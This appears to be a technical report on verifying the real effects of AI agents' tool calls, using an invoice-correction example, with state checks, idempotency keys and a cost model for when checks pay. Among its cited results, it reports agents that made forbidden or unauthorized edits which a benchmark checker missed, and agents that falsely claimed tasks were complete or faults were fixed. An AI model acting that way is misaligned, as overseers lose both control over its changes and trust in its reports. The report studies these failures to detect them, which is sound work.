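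A model's internal activity can also carry some information about whether a tool's reply is false. In the arithmetic test, Yang, Song and colleagues trained simple detectors on the internal activity of three open models. Among the numbers a model had accepted, the detectors separated correct from false with an AUROC of at least 0.99. But the models could solve most of those problems themselves, so they had something to compare the tool's number with.

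### The agent's misreport and the tool's

If a tool's report is correct but the agent misstates it, the log can reveal the contradiction. A model can sometimes find the contradiction when it has a specific criterion to test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a model judge caught an email that promised a handbook missing from the tool call. Better judges, better prompts and the checks in Kaynar and colleagues' monitor can all help catch this kind of error.

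A log can't show that a tool misreported what it did. The agent repeats the tool's report, so its message matches the log, and reading the log more carefully only confirms the match. *RECEIPT* points out that a classifier can mistake a skipped command for a successful one, because both return status 0.

*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that controlled a machine for coating mirrors. Different devices in the machine expected a command's arguments in different forms. The control software accepted a command in one of these forms but discarded it and logged nothing, so the caller believed a power supply was on when it was still off.

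In such cases the agent needs more information about the system. When *RECEIPT*'s software showed agents what each command was waiting for, false claims of success across five models fell from 34 to 9, with no change to the models. The low telecom figure in Advani's study may have a similar cause, since the simulated customer could check the system's state independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. For the coating machine, the paper prescribes a second call after every command to read the device's state.

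## What makes a state check independent and complete?

The extra call that reads the coating machine's power supply after each command is about the simplest possible state check. How much such a check proves depends on which condition it tests, what route it uses to read the system, and when it does so.

### Writing the postcondition

Checking only that the ledger has a row for INV-2207 can't confirm that the invoice was corrected, because the row was there before the call, with the wrong amount. The check passes whether the tool server made the change, did nothing, or wrote some other amount. Checking that a record exists fails this way for every update, since the record already exists. A condition that passes before the call can't show whether the call worked, so running the check beforehand is an easy way to find useless conditions.

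A stricter condition for the invoice is

P(S') = [exactly one row has the number INV-2207] ∧ [its amount = 1,240.50]

The check takes the amount from the employee's message so that it catches typing errors by the agent. Requiring exactly one row catches a tool that added a second row instead of changing the first.

Counting matters most for actions that must happen only once. In a test task that Mansoor and colleagues built, an agent has to create a customer record, activate the customer and send exactly one welcome message. Their published postcondition requires only that the status is active and the activation time is not empty, so a run that sent three welcome messages would pass.

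Some checks described as postconditions test only the tool's reply, not the system the tool was meant to change. *ToolGate* (2026), a method for verifying tool calls, tests the reply's fields. In its worked example, a weather tool fails the test because its reply contains no humidity. This is a sensible way to check a reply's form, but a false "Invoice INV-2207 updated." would pass a test of this kind. The blog post *Reliable Agents Verify Every Tool Call* rightly warns that tool responses are only claims, yet one of its example postconditions is that the system returns a message ID after sending a message. Because that ID is part of the response, an independent check would look for the message in the mail server's record of delivered messages.

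### Checking that nothing else changed

P still passes if the tool server also overwrote INV-2208. A complete check must also confirm that nothing else changed, which requires comparing S' with S.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use office software, shows how to write this condition down. It copies the database tables before and after a run and computes three sets: rows added, rows deleted, and rows with the same key but different contents. The task fails unless every difference either matches an expected change, with the expected count, or affects only fields on an ignore list, such as the time of the last update. For the invoice, no rows may be added or deleted, and the only changed row must be INV-2207, with its amount changed from 1,204.50 to 1,240.50. If the ledger keeps a history table, the new history entry must also be listed as an expected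 change.

A check that looks only at the goal can miss changes elsewhere. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared the full database before and after runs in a simulated company. In one task, the agent had to wait for a board's approval before making a change. Three models that weren't used in developing the test made forbidden edits in 20 runs of this task. In 18 of them, the agent left the change's status alone and edited something else, such as its description or closing notes. The benchmark's own checker, which looked at the status and at whether an incident had been reopened, passed all 18. Khurdi designed the tasks to provoke such damage, so the numbers don't show how common it is in ordinary work.

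The log is enough to find some unwanted changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on email, calendar and ticket tasks and found that 12.8% of the runs that reached the goal also made a change the user had not authorized. The share was 4.1% after excluding tasks where the request was ambiguous and the agent should have asked. The agents made these changes through separate tool calls, so a gateway would have logged them. The before-and-after comparison is needed to find changes that a tool makes but that don't appear in its response.

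Such comparisons are easy in a benchmark, where each run has its own database that nobody else is using. In a live ledger, colleagues edit other invoices between the first copy and the second, so the comparison also shows their changes. The ledger's change log is often more practical. If the tool server has its own account in the ledger, the operator can list every change that account made in the minute around the call. The list should contain one change. Changes triggered by automatic rules may appear under other accounts, so the search has to include those accounts too.

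Outside services sometimes provide a similar record. The payments company Stripe sends its customers automatic messages, called webhook events, about changes to their objects. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* advises customers to put their own identifier in each new object, so that they can match an event to their records even if the original response never arrived.

The search also runs in the opposite direction from P. It starts with the changes in the change log and looks for log entries that report them, so it finds changes that nobody reported. P finds reported changes that never happened, because it starts with a log entry and looks for the change in the ledger. Auditors make the same distinction under *AS 1105*, a standard from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which makes the relevance of evidence depend partly on whether a test looks for overstatement or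 understatement.

If there is no change log, the operator can do a rougher check by comparing totals from before and after the correction. The sum of all invoices should rise by exactly 36.00, and their number should stay the same. An overwritten INV-2208 would make the sum wrong unless another error cancelled it out. But neither totals nor a full comparison of the ledger will reveal an email to the supplier, because the email is in another system, so "nothing else changed" can only refer to the systems the operator checked.

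### How independent is the reading?

A state check is useful only if whatever made the response wrong doesn't make the reading wrong in the same way. The operator can ask the same server again, read through another server, query the system of record directly with separate credentials, or ask the other party to the transaction. This table gives the likely answer, for some common faults, to the question of whether the fault would mislead the check too:

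| Fault | Same server | Another server | System of record, separate credentials | Other party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server reports success too early or without looking | Only if it answers from memory | No | No | No |
| Server garbles a name or value when writing and again when reading | Yes | If it shares the faulty code | No | No |
| Server is connected to a test copy of the ledger | Yes | If it has the same settings | No | No |
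| Server lies | Yes | If the same people control it | No | No |
| System of record is itself wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually not |

Reading a record back from the same server can reveal errors that the server's first response didn't show. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a calendar, a task list and a mail client whose interfaces changed without notice. In one case, an agent had learned to list an event's participants in a field named `attendees`, which the service then renamed `guests`. When the agent used the old name, the service reported that it had accepted the request but stored the event without participants. When agents made this kind of mistake and then read the stored record through the same service, they corrected the mistake in 94 of 97 runs. Instructing agents to read back every result raised their success rate from 46% to 91%, or from 23% to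 69% when the documentation didn't explain what the values meant.

This worked because the services' read tools didn't repeat the error. Some of the changes reversed the meaning of a number, so that priority 1 changed from highest to lowest. A read tool that returned "1" would have seemed to confirm the agent's request, but these tools returned words such as "Highest". The Windows file server, however, wrote the content for `a:b` into a hidden stream. If the operator asked it to read `a:b`, it would probably open the same stream and return the right text, which would hide the error.

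Having a program compare the reading with the postcondition is also better than leaving the comparison to the agent. When Xu and colleagues made every write return the stored record, success rose from 45% to 79%, but in 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a record that showed the wrong state and did nothing about it.

Checking the state through a second server avoids faults specific to the first server's code. But both servers may use the same software library or the same delayed copy of the database, so they aren't necessarily independent sources.

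In a direct query, the operator's own program reads the ledger without going through the tool server. The program should have its own credentials. If it uses the tool server's connection settings and these point to a test copy, the query will find 1,240.50 there while the real ledger still has 1,204.50. The program's account should also be read-only, so that checking can't change anything. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks whether agents have completed tasks on computers and phones, allows only a fixed list of read commands and compares a fingerprint of the inspected data before and after the check.

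The other party can reveal errors that the ledger can't. The supplier knows what it billed, and the bank knows whether it paid. Auditors have long experience with such requests, and PCAOB's *AS 2310* has rules for them that carry over well:

- The auditor should send the request to the other party directly and receive the answer directly. For an agent's payment, this means not sending the question through the tool server under test.
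- A blank form, which asks the other party to fill in the amount, may give more reliable evidence than a form that states the amount and asks for agreement. "What do we owe on INV-2207?" is therefore better than "Do we owe 1,240.50?", though fewer people may answer.
- A request to reply only in case of disagreement gives much weaker evidence. A supplier's silence doesn't show that the amount is right.

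The standard also tells auditors to consider the other party's motives. A supplier that has been paid twice may be slow to mention it.

### True, false and unknown

In the design by Mansoor and colleagues, the verifier checks the state and returns true if the postcondition holds, false if it doesn't, and unknown if the reading doesn't show which. Unknown results are common in practice because the query times out, the account lacks permission, or the supplier hasn't answered. A program that can record only "passed" or "failed" will turn these cases into false reassurance or false alarms.

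Results from Sun and colleagues suggest that it helps to let a checker answer "unknown". Their system can mark a requirement as met after one read of stored data, such as a file or database, but needs two separate pieces of contrary evidence to mark it as unmet. It never counts the agent's own claim to have finished as confirmation. On a set of Android tasks, the system reached a verdict in 82% of runs and was right in 95.1% of those. A competing method, which had a model write a checking script for each task and always gave a verdict, was right in 82.4% of runs. The runs Sun's system left undecided were probably harder, but even if they are all counted as "failed", it agreed with the benchmark in 90.5% of runs. Across three test environments, it rejected about 80% of the agents' false reports of completion.

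Timing is the main reason to treat a negative result with more suspicion than a positive one. Let L be the time an update takes to reach the copy of the database that the check reads, and t the time between the write and the reading. For a correct update,

P(false alarm) = P(L > t)

Suppose 2% of updates take longer than one second to arrive and 0.01% take longer than a minute. A check after one second then raises a false alarm for 200 of every 10,000 correct updates, and a check after a minute raises one for 1 of every 10,000. Somebody has to spend time on each false alarm, and an agent that responds by repeating a payment pays twice.

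Most updates arrive immediately, so polling wastes less time than waiting a minute before every check. The program might read the row after 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63 seconds and stop as soon as it finds 1,240.50. The old amount means "unknown" until the last reading, when it means "false". The operator should set the deadline from delays measured in that system. Reading the main database instead of a copy usually avoids the delay, if the ledger's owner allows it.

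A reading can also be correct when taken but soon stop being true. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of repair tasks for agents, includes an experiment in which an outside process restored a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed, each time after a test write that succeeded just before the fault came back. In the other six, it reported the fault as unresolved. When another program might undo a change, it is worth checking again some time later before an irreversible step such as a payment.

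### What idempotency keys do

If the check can't show whether a payment went through, the agent may have to send it again. An idempotency key makes this safe. The client attaches a unique label to the request and keeps the same label whenever it resends the request, and the server performs the action at most once per label.

Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works in the first version of its interface. Stripe saves its response to the first request with a given key and returns that response to any repeat with the same key, even if it was a server error. If the repeat has different parameters, such as another amount, Stripe returns an error. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours. After it deletes a key, a repeat counts as a new request and could pay the invoice twice.

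Repeating a request is no substitute for a state check, because the reply is a copy of the old one and can be outdated. After an outage, Stripe tries to complete or clean up failed operations, so a payment may exist even though repeating the request with the same idempotency key still returns the original error. Stripe tells customers to treat such an error as an unknown outcome and look up the payment. Version 2 of Stripe's API instead tries to finish incomplete work when the request is repeated.

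The choice of key matters too. Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content and a time period:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

If the program computes a new key for each attempt, a repeat that falls into the next time period gets a different key and no protection against duplication. The same happens if the agent words a welcome message slightly differently the second time. Two intended payments of the same amount to the same supplier within one period could also get the same key, and the second would never happen. It is safer to create a random key once for each intended action, store it, and use it for every attempt, which is close to what Stripe recommends.

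*Callability Is Not Operability* explains that a state check shows the agent which of two possible states it is in. A key makes the same next step safe in both states, but it doesn't show whether the invoice has been paid.

### How well does checking before a retry work?

The experiment by Mansoor and colleagues, published in August 2026, combines both methods. They ran an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model, in a simulated environment. One task was the customer activation described above, and in the other the agent had to update an invoice and create a matching record. The simulator injected four kinds of faults with these probabilities:

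| Fault level | Timeout after dispatch | Delayed visibility | Partial success | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 5% | 3% | 2% |
| Medium | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| High | 35% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

The baseline agent repeated a failed call without checking and used no keys. The other agent had a wrapper around its tools. After an ambiguous response, the wrapper waited, tested the postcondition, and repeated the call with its key only if the test returned false. Both agents could repeat a call once. There were 300 runs, 25 for each combination of two tasks, three fault levels and two methods. Both methods faced the same sequence of faults.

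| Task and fault level | Success, baseline | Success, wrapper | Duplicate effects, baseline | Duplicate effects, wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

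The improvement is clearest for the customer task at the high fault level, where success rose from 64% to 100% and the share of runs with duplicate effects fell from 72% to 20%. Neither difference is plausibly due to chance. For the same task at the low and medium levels, the reductions in duplicates narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622), although the paper's text describes the reduction as significant in all settings. Each percentage is based on 25 runs, so the 20% is five runs and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%.

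The task requires exactly one welcome message, yet the success rate was 100% even though a fifth of the runs had duplicates. This is probably because the published postcondition doesn't count messages.

In a separate ablation, a test that removes parts of a method to see which ones matter, they compared three versions on the customer task at the medium fault level:

| Version | Success | Duplicate effects |
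|---|---|---|
| Retry only | about 58% | about 42% |
| Verify only, never retry | about 80% | about 20% |
| Verify before retry | about 72% | about 28% |

Most of the gain comes from checking, and the version that never repeated a call did at least as well as the full method. Each retry can introduce another fault or duplicate. According to the paper, these percentages shouldn't be compared with the main results because the configuration was different. The two numbers in each row add up to 100%, so duplicates seem to have counted as failures this time, which would be the better definition.

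The wrapper accepts every plain success without checking it, so the experiment doesn't measure how well state checks catch false successes. It supports checking before a retry, which is a narrower recommendation than checking after a success.

*Callability Is Not Operability* tests false reports. In some runs the tool reported success when the postcondition was false, and in others it reported failure when the requested state already held. Access to a check of the postcondition reduced wrong final claims by 27.8 percentage points across 144 matched pairs of runs. The reduction was 47.9 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 35.4 for Qwen 3.7 Plus and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already cautious enough in its final reports to avoid these errors. In a smaller test of 27 pairs, where the tool completed only part of a job but reported more, the reduction was 51.9 points. The faults were simulated and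 chosen so that a check would matter, so these results don't show how often a check would find a problem in ordinary use.

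## When is a state check worth its cost?

A state check costs something on every call but helps only on the few calls where the log is wrong. Whether it pays depends on the kind of call, such as a change to an invoice amount, and on six numbers:

- p, the divergence rate, is the share of logged successes of this kind that don't match their effects.
- s is the chance that the check catches a divergence when there is one.
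- V, the avoidable loss, is the part of the harm that the operator prevents by catching a divergence at once.
- c is the cost of one check.
- f, the false-alarm rate, is the share of correct calls for which the check reports a mismatch.
- A is the cost of a false alarm, usually somebody's time.

Let H be the whole harm from a divergence that nobody catches. If the operator relies on the log, the average loss per call is p·H. If the operator checks, every call costs c. A caught divergence still does the harm that nobody could avoid any more, H − V. A missed one does the full harm H, and a false alarm costs A. The average loss per call with checking is therefore

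c + p·s·(H − V) + p·(1 − s)·H + (1 − p)·f·A

Subtracting this from p·H leaves p·s·V − c − (1 − p)·f·A. H has dropped out, so nobody needs to estimate it. The operator should check when

p·s·V > c + (1 − p)·f·A

V is probably the hardest of the six to estimate, and it can be much smaller than the harm. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong address, the harm may be large, but V is close to zero because finding out a second later doesn't bring the email back. If the ledger has the wrong amount for INV-2207 and accounts will pay it on Friday, an immediate check prevents a wrong payment. But if a reconciliation on Thursday would find the error, V covers only the harm done before Thursday. V is zero if alarms go to a mailbox that nobody reads.

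### False alarms can decide the answer

Suppose p = 0.5%, s = 0.95, V = $10, c = $0.01, f = 2% and A = $2. The check prevents an average loss of 0.005 × 0.95 × $10 = $0.0475 per call. It costs $0.01 + 0.995 × 0.02 × $2 = $0.0498, about four fifths of which comes from false alarms. The check costs slightly more than it saves, so the operator should skip it.

Now suppose the program reads the ledger later, when more of the updates have arrived, and f falls to 0.2%. The cost drops to $0.0140 and the check is clearly worthwhile. Over 10,000 calls the two versions compare as follows:

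| | f = 2% | f = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented | $475 | $475 |
| Cost of the checks | $100 | $100 |
| Cost of false alarms | $398 (199 alarms) | $40 (20 alarms) |
| Net result | −$23 | +$335 |

With f at 2%, about four alarms in five are false, and staff may soon stop taking them seriously. The same problem affects programs that look for invented references in papers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of such programs, concludes that checking with a language model is worthwhile only in a narrow range of settings, where either errors are common or a person filters out the false alarms afterwards.

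Reading again before alerting anyone is often a cheap way to cut f. In AWS's SimpleDB database, all copies of the data usually agree within a second, according to AWS's *Consistency*. In the example, about 2.5% of first readings show a mismatch, so rereading for those calls adds $0.00025 to the average cost. Some databases also offer a read that always includes the latest writes. In DynamoDB, another AWS database, such a read uses twice as many billing units as an ordinary one, according to the price list *Amazon DynamoDB*. Even if the whole cost of the check doubled to $0.02, it would still be worth paying with f at 0.2%.

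V shrinks as the agent keeps working, so a delayed check is worth less. With f at 0.2%, the check in the example is worth its cost as long as V stays above $2.94. A depends on how mismatches are handled. Two dollars is plausible if a clerk glances at the ledger, but if the software responds to every mismatch by repeating a payment, a false alarm might cost $100. The check would then lose money even with f at 0.2%.

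Solving the rule for p gives the divergence rate at which the check breaks even:

p* = (c + f·A) / (s·V + f·A)

The break-even rate is 0.52% when f is 2% and 0.15% when f is 0.2%. For a perfect check (s = 1 and f = 0), it simplifies to c/V, or 0.1%. The operator only needs enough spot checks to tell whether p is above or below the break-even rate.

The rule can give a misleading result if V is an average over very different faults. Suppose that 0.45% of calls lose an update, which costs $4, and 0.05% overwrite another invoice, which costs $64. Then p is 0.5% and the average V is $10, as before. A check that reads only the requested row finds all the lost updates and none of the overwrites, so s is 0.9. Multiplying the three numbers gives a benefit of $0.045 per call, but the real benefit is 0.0045 × $4 = $0.018. When the faults differ this much, the operator should calculate p·s·V for each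 kind and add the results.

### The same rule in factories

Manufacturers face a similar question when they decide whether to inspect incoming parts. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming's book *Out of the Crisis*. Let k1 be the cost of inspecting one part and k2 the cost of repairing the finished product if that part is defective. Inspecting nothing is cheapest if the share of defective parts is below k1/k2, and inspecting everything is cheapest if the share is above it. The threshold k1/k2 is the break-even rate c/V for a perfect check.

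In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every incoming circuit for $0.30. A defective circuit cost $30 to repair later, so testing would break even at a defect rate of 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were defective. Testing therefore wasted about $0.296 per circuit, or nearly $18 on a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could inspect a transaction for $0.25, and an error it missed cost $500 to correct. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so inspecting every transaction made sense.

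Deming assumed that the factory tests every finished product and so always discovers a defective part. Nobody tests most agents' work this way, and an unpaid supplier may be the first to notice an error. That makes V harder to estimate than k2. The all-or-none answer also depends on a steady error rate. If divergences cluster, as they do when a mail queue is stuck or a command contains quotation marks, the operator can do better by checking only the calls at risk. Even when routine inspection is skipped, SPC for Excel advises inspecting enough material to know that the supplier's process remains stable. Random spot checks serve the same purpose for a tool server.

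An operator may also have to choose between a cheap check and a stronger one. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a rule for this choice. In the symbols used here, the stronger check is worth buying if

c₂ − c₁ ≤ V·(1 − g)·p·(s₂ − s₁)

where g is the chance that the next step fails by itself, in which case removing the earlier error gains nothing. Suppose that reading the invoice back through the same tool server costs $0.01 and catches 60% of divergences, while a direct query of the ledger costs $0.03 and catches 95%. With p = 0.5%, V = $10 and g = 0, the additional catches are worth $0.0175 per call, less than the extra $0.02. If V is $20, they are worth $0.035 and the direct query is the better choice.

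The paper's model also allows for a check that uses few resources but gets worse when the tool does, because both share a fault. Watching for signs of trouble and switching to another check is then worthwhile, but only if the signs are informative and the best check depends on whether the fault is present. The paper tests these results in simulations of the model itself, so the simulations confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about real agents.

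### A logged success as a premise of the next action

The cost rule takes V as given, but V depends on what the agent does next. The accuracy of the logged response "Invoice INV-2207 updated." matters a great deal if the agent is about to pay the supplier and very little if it is about to file a note. For the payment, the logged success is a premise, meaning it must be true for the payment to be right.

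*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) applies this to agents that keep memories between sessions. In its example, an agent remembers a shipping address the user gave it sixty days ago. Nothing contradicts the address, and the agent's recorded confidence in it is 0.72. If the agent is about to send routine printed documents, checking the address is more trouble than an occasional mistake. If it is about to ship something valuable, it should confirm the address first, and decline to ship if it can't. The memory is the same in both cases, so no score based on the memory alone can give the right answer for both.

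The paper studies stored memories, not gateway logs, so applying it to logged responses is an inference. The inference seems reasonable because the mathematics depends only on the probability that a premise is false. But the paper estimates that probability from features such as a memory's age and source, and those estimates would not apply to logged responses. A memory often becomes false because the world changes, whereas a logged success may be false from the start.

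The argument relies on the classical idea of the value of information, which is how much knowing something before a decision improves the expected result. Information has no such value if it could not change the decision. Checking the ledger may make the operator much more certain about it, but this doesn't improve the expected result if the agent will pay regardless of what the check finds.

Suppose the premise is false with probability p = 0.1, and the check has reliability r = 0.9, meaning it gives the right answer 90% of the time whether the premise is true or false. The check confirms the premise in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, and the chance that the premise is false then falls to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. In the other 18% of cases the check reports a mismatch, and the chance that the premise is false rises to 0.09/0.18 = 50%.

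Suppose acting on a false premise causes a loss of 50, and acting without a check causes an average loss of 5. The check finds a match 82% of the time, and acting then has an expected loss of 0.61. It finds a mismatch the other 18% of the time, and acting then has an expected loss of 25. If the agent acts regardless of the result, its average loss is 0.82 × 0.61 + 0.18 × 25, which is still 5, so the check helps only if a mismatch changes what the agent does. If the agent declines after a mismatch, and declining causes a loss of 10, the average loss falls by 0.18 × (25 − 10) = 2.7, which is more than the 0.5 that the check adds.

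### Higher stakes can make a check pointless

Keep all these numbers and change only the loss from acting on a false premise. The expected costs of the three choices are:

| Loss if the premise is false | Proceed | Check first | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | **1.5** | 2.0 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | **2.8** | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10.5 | **10** |

At a loss of 15, the agent should proceed without checking. Even after a mismatch, the expected loss from proceeding would be 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, which is less than the loss from declining, so the check could not change the decision. At 50, a mismatch would change the decision, and checking has the lowest expected loss. At 1,000, the agent should decline without checking. Even after a confirmation, there would be a 1.2% chance of losing 1,000, an expected loss of 12.2, so the agent would still decline, and the 0.5 spent on the check would be wasted.

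The best choice changes from proceeding to checking at a loss of about 26, and from checking to declining at 770. The cost rule gives the same lower threshold. Here s is 0.9 and f is 0.1. A is 10 because a false alarm makes the agent decline unnecessarily, and V is the loss minus 10 because declining after a caught error still costs 10. At a loss of 50, the rule gives a benefit of 3.6 and a cost of 1.4. The gain of 2.2 matches the difference between 5 and 2.8 in the table.

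But the rule compares checking only with proceeding, not with declining. At a loss of 1,000, it strongly favours checking, even though declining is better still. For high-stakes calls, the operator therefore also has to ask whether a good result from the check would be enough to justify the action.

Instead of declining, the operator can look for a better check. With r = 0.99 and the same price, checking first costs about 2.6 on average when the loss is 1,000, far less than declining. Two checks with r = 0.9 also work, though either alone is worthless. If the agent runs the second only after the first confirms the premise, and pays only if both confirm it, the average cost is about 4.6. The two checks' errors must be independent, which rules out querying the same outdated copy of a ledger twice.

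The paper proves the general result for any p, r and c. If the check is imperfect, the agent should decline without checking once the loss is high enough. If the check is perfect, checking remains the best choice however much the loss grows, provided it costs less than (1 − p) times the cost of declining, which is 9 in this example.

### What happened in simulated tests

Wang and colleagues built these ideas into a program called AMV-Guard, which sits between an agent and its tools. Before the agent takes an action that changes something, AMV-Guard identifies the premises the action depends on and estimates how likely each is to be false. It runs the available check with the greatest net value, updates its estimates, and repeats this until no check is worth running. It then lets the action proceed, declines it, or tells the agent what has changed so that the agent can propose something else.

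The test used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment with contacts, messages and phone settings, and secretly changed facts that the agent remembered. It had 640 cases, each run three times. The main percentages leave out 40 cases in which the action the agent first proposed was wrong. The test charged more units for some checks than for others, and 1 unit for a check at the low end.

| Policy | Harmful actions let through | Average cost of checks | Cases in which an approved action ran |
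|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.67% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 23.67% | 1.976 | 62.67% |
| Choose checks in advance | 0% | 1.843 | 38.83% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.219 | 44.17% |

The policy that checked everything still let through harmful actions in nearly a quarter of cases. It ran the lowest-cost checks first, some of which were right only 70% of the time, and then proceeded unless a premise was still unknown. It did not test whether a weak confirmation was good enough for the action. The policy that chose its checks in advance used the same risk estimates as AMV-Guard and also had no harmful actions. So avoiding harmful actions seems to depend mainly on weighing the evidence before acting, while the 34% saving seems to come from choosing each check based on the last result. A policy that checked everything and then weighed the results sensibly might also have done little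 harm.

Two thirds of the actions first proposed were harmful, and AMV-Guard let through every safe one. Overall, it proceeded in 44.17% of cases. In 31.83%, the agent finished without an approved action after being told what had changed, and in 24% the program declined. In an accounts department where 99.5% of logged successes are true, such a gate should proceed far more often. The 0% figure leaves out the agent's own planning mistakes. When these are included, 7.03% of all runs ended in a harmful action.

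AMV-Guard did less well in AppWorld, the simulated personal apps. This test used only the part of the program that decides whether to check, on 100 tasks, each run with correct memories and again with outdated ones. AMV-Guard let through harmful actions in 7.89% of cases, compared with 6.32% for checking everything, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty. But checking everything cost 5.6 units, and the agent completed only 11% of its tasks. With AMV-Guard, the cost was 2.09 units and the agent completed 28%.

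In a separate simulation of 2,000 harder cases, checking everything had the lowest rate of harm, 0.55%, compared with 1.2% for a simpler version of AMV-Guard that checks selectively and 14.2% for never checking. But when the cost of the checks is added to the losses from bad decisions, checking everything cost 0.89 per case, compared with 0.68 for never checking and 0.42 for the simpler AMV-Guard.

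Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and the memories the same. AMV-Guard checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss ones and 62.8% of high-loss ones. It let through no harmful actions at the high level but 64.2% at the medium level, where it treated most of the errors as too minor to be worth preventing. An operator who sets the losses too low will unintentionally get the same leniency. Wang and colleagues warn that a wrong loss estimate silently moves the boundary between proceeding and declining, and they recommend documenting and auditing any estimates entered by hand.

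### Should the agent or the gateway apply the rule?

An agent could weigh these costs itself, but many models do it badly. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) asked seven models to decide when to test an unreliable partner's work, and gave them all the probabilities and costs. In 32 scenarios the best choice was to buy no test, but Claude Sonnet 5 bought one in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Altogether the models bought 108 unnecessary tests, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by 0.046.

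Some models also skipped tests that were worth running, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in 8 of 42 scenarios. But GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at every stage in 96.9% of all scenarios, so at least one current model can do the task well.

Giving the model explicit probabilities may help. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026), agents chose better between looking further and committing to an answer when they had estimates of how likely they were to be right. The estimates needed a statistical correction, which reduced the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy on a set of factual questions from 62 percentage points to 3. Chu and Huang had less success supplying exact probabilities in 24 of their scenarios, where Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of its eight mistakes but made five new ones.

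The timing of checks can matter more than their number. *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports that a coding agent solved 76.6% of its tasks when a verifier checked 4% of its steps, all in the closing phase, and 75.0% when the verifier checked 21% at regular intervals. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a value-of-information rule to decide when an agent should interrupt its user with a question. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds in four kinds of task.

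For logged tool calls, the operator can avoid the agent's misjudgements by putting the rule in the gateway. The calculation takes a few lines of code once someone supplies the six numbers for each kind of call and the cost of declining. The gateway can then run the check before it forwards a payment, even if the agent would have skipped it.

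## What does it cost to check every effect?

An operator who checks every change doesn't need the six estimates that a gateway applying the cost rule needs for each kind of call. *Reliable Agents Verify Every Tool Call* recommends this simpler policy. The agent takes one step, a check confirms the postcondition, and the program saves the resulting state before the agent continues. As of February 2026, Anthropic's *Computer use tool* similarly advised that agents operating a screen take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the outcome.

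### The case for checking everything

A tool's reply is only a claim, and over a long task even a low rate of false claims adds up. If each logged success is false with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one false success in n calls) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 0.5%, a task with 100 changes has a 39% chance of at least one false success. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes the same model for agents' own errors. In practice, false successes often cluster, so they would affect fewer tasks than the formula predicts, but each affected task would contain more of them.

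Later steps then build on the false one. Kaynar and colleagues call it silent ingestion when an agent accepts bad data on first contact, without retrying or flagging it, and bases its answer on it. Agents often fail to recover from early errors. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After its first mistake, the agent solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% it never detected the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the step before it was wrong. These were the agents' own mistakes, not false tool replies, and some of the clustering may come from hard stretches of a task, not from one error causing the next.

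A false success in the log is also hard to find afterwards. When Rahman and colleagues asked six strong models to locate the first mistake in a failed run, the best result was 26.8% for software engineering and 32.3% for computer use. Checking the system's state after every call would show immediately which logged success was false.

The last argument for checking every effect is that selective checks leave gaps. If the gateway checks only payments above $1,000, a malicious tool server can cheat on payments of $900. Checking every effect leaves the server no unchecked calls to exploit, even if the operator underestimates a possible loss.

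There is good evidence that compulsory checking catches errors. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), agents built 3D design models. In 22 of 156 attempts, an agent claimed to have finished a model that looked valid but failed at least one requirement. When agents had to measure the model before claiming completion, this happened in 5 of 156. The share of completion claims that were correct rose from 64% to 96%, but the share of attempts in which agents claimed completion fell from 98% to 81%.

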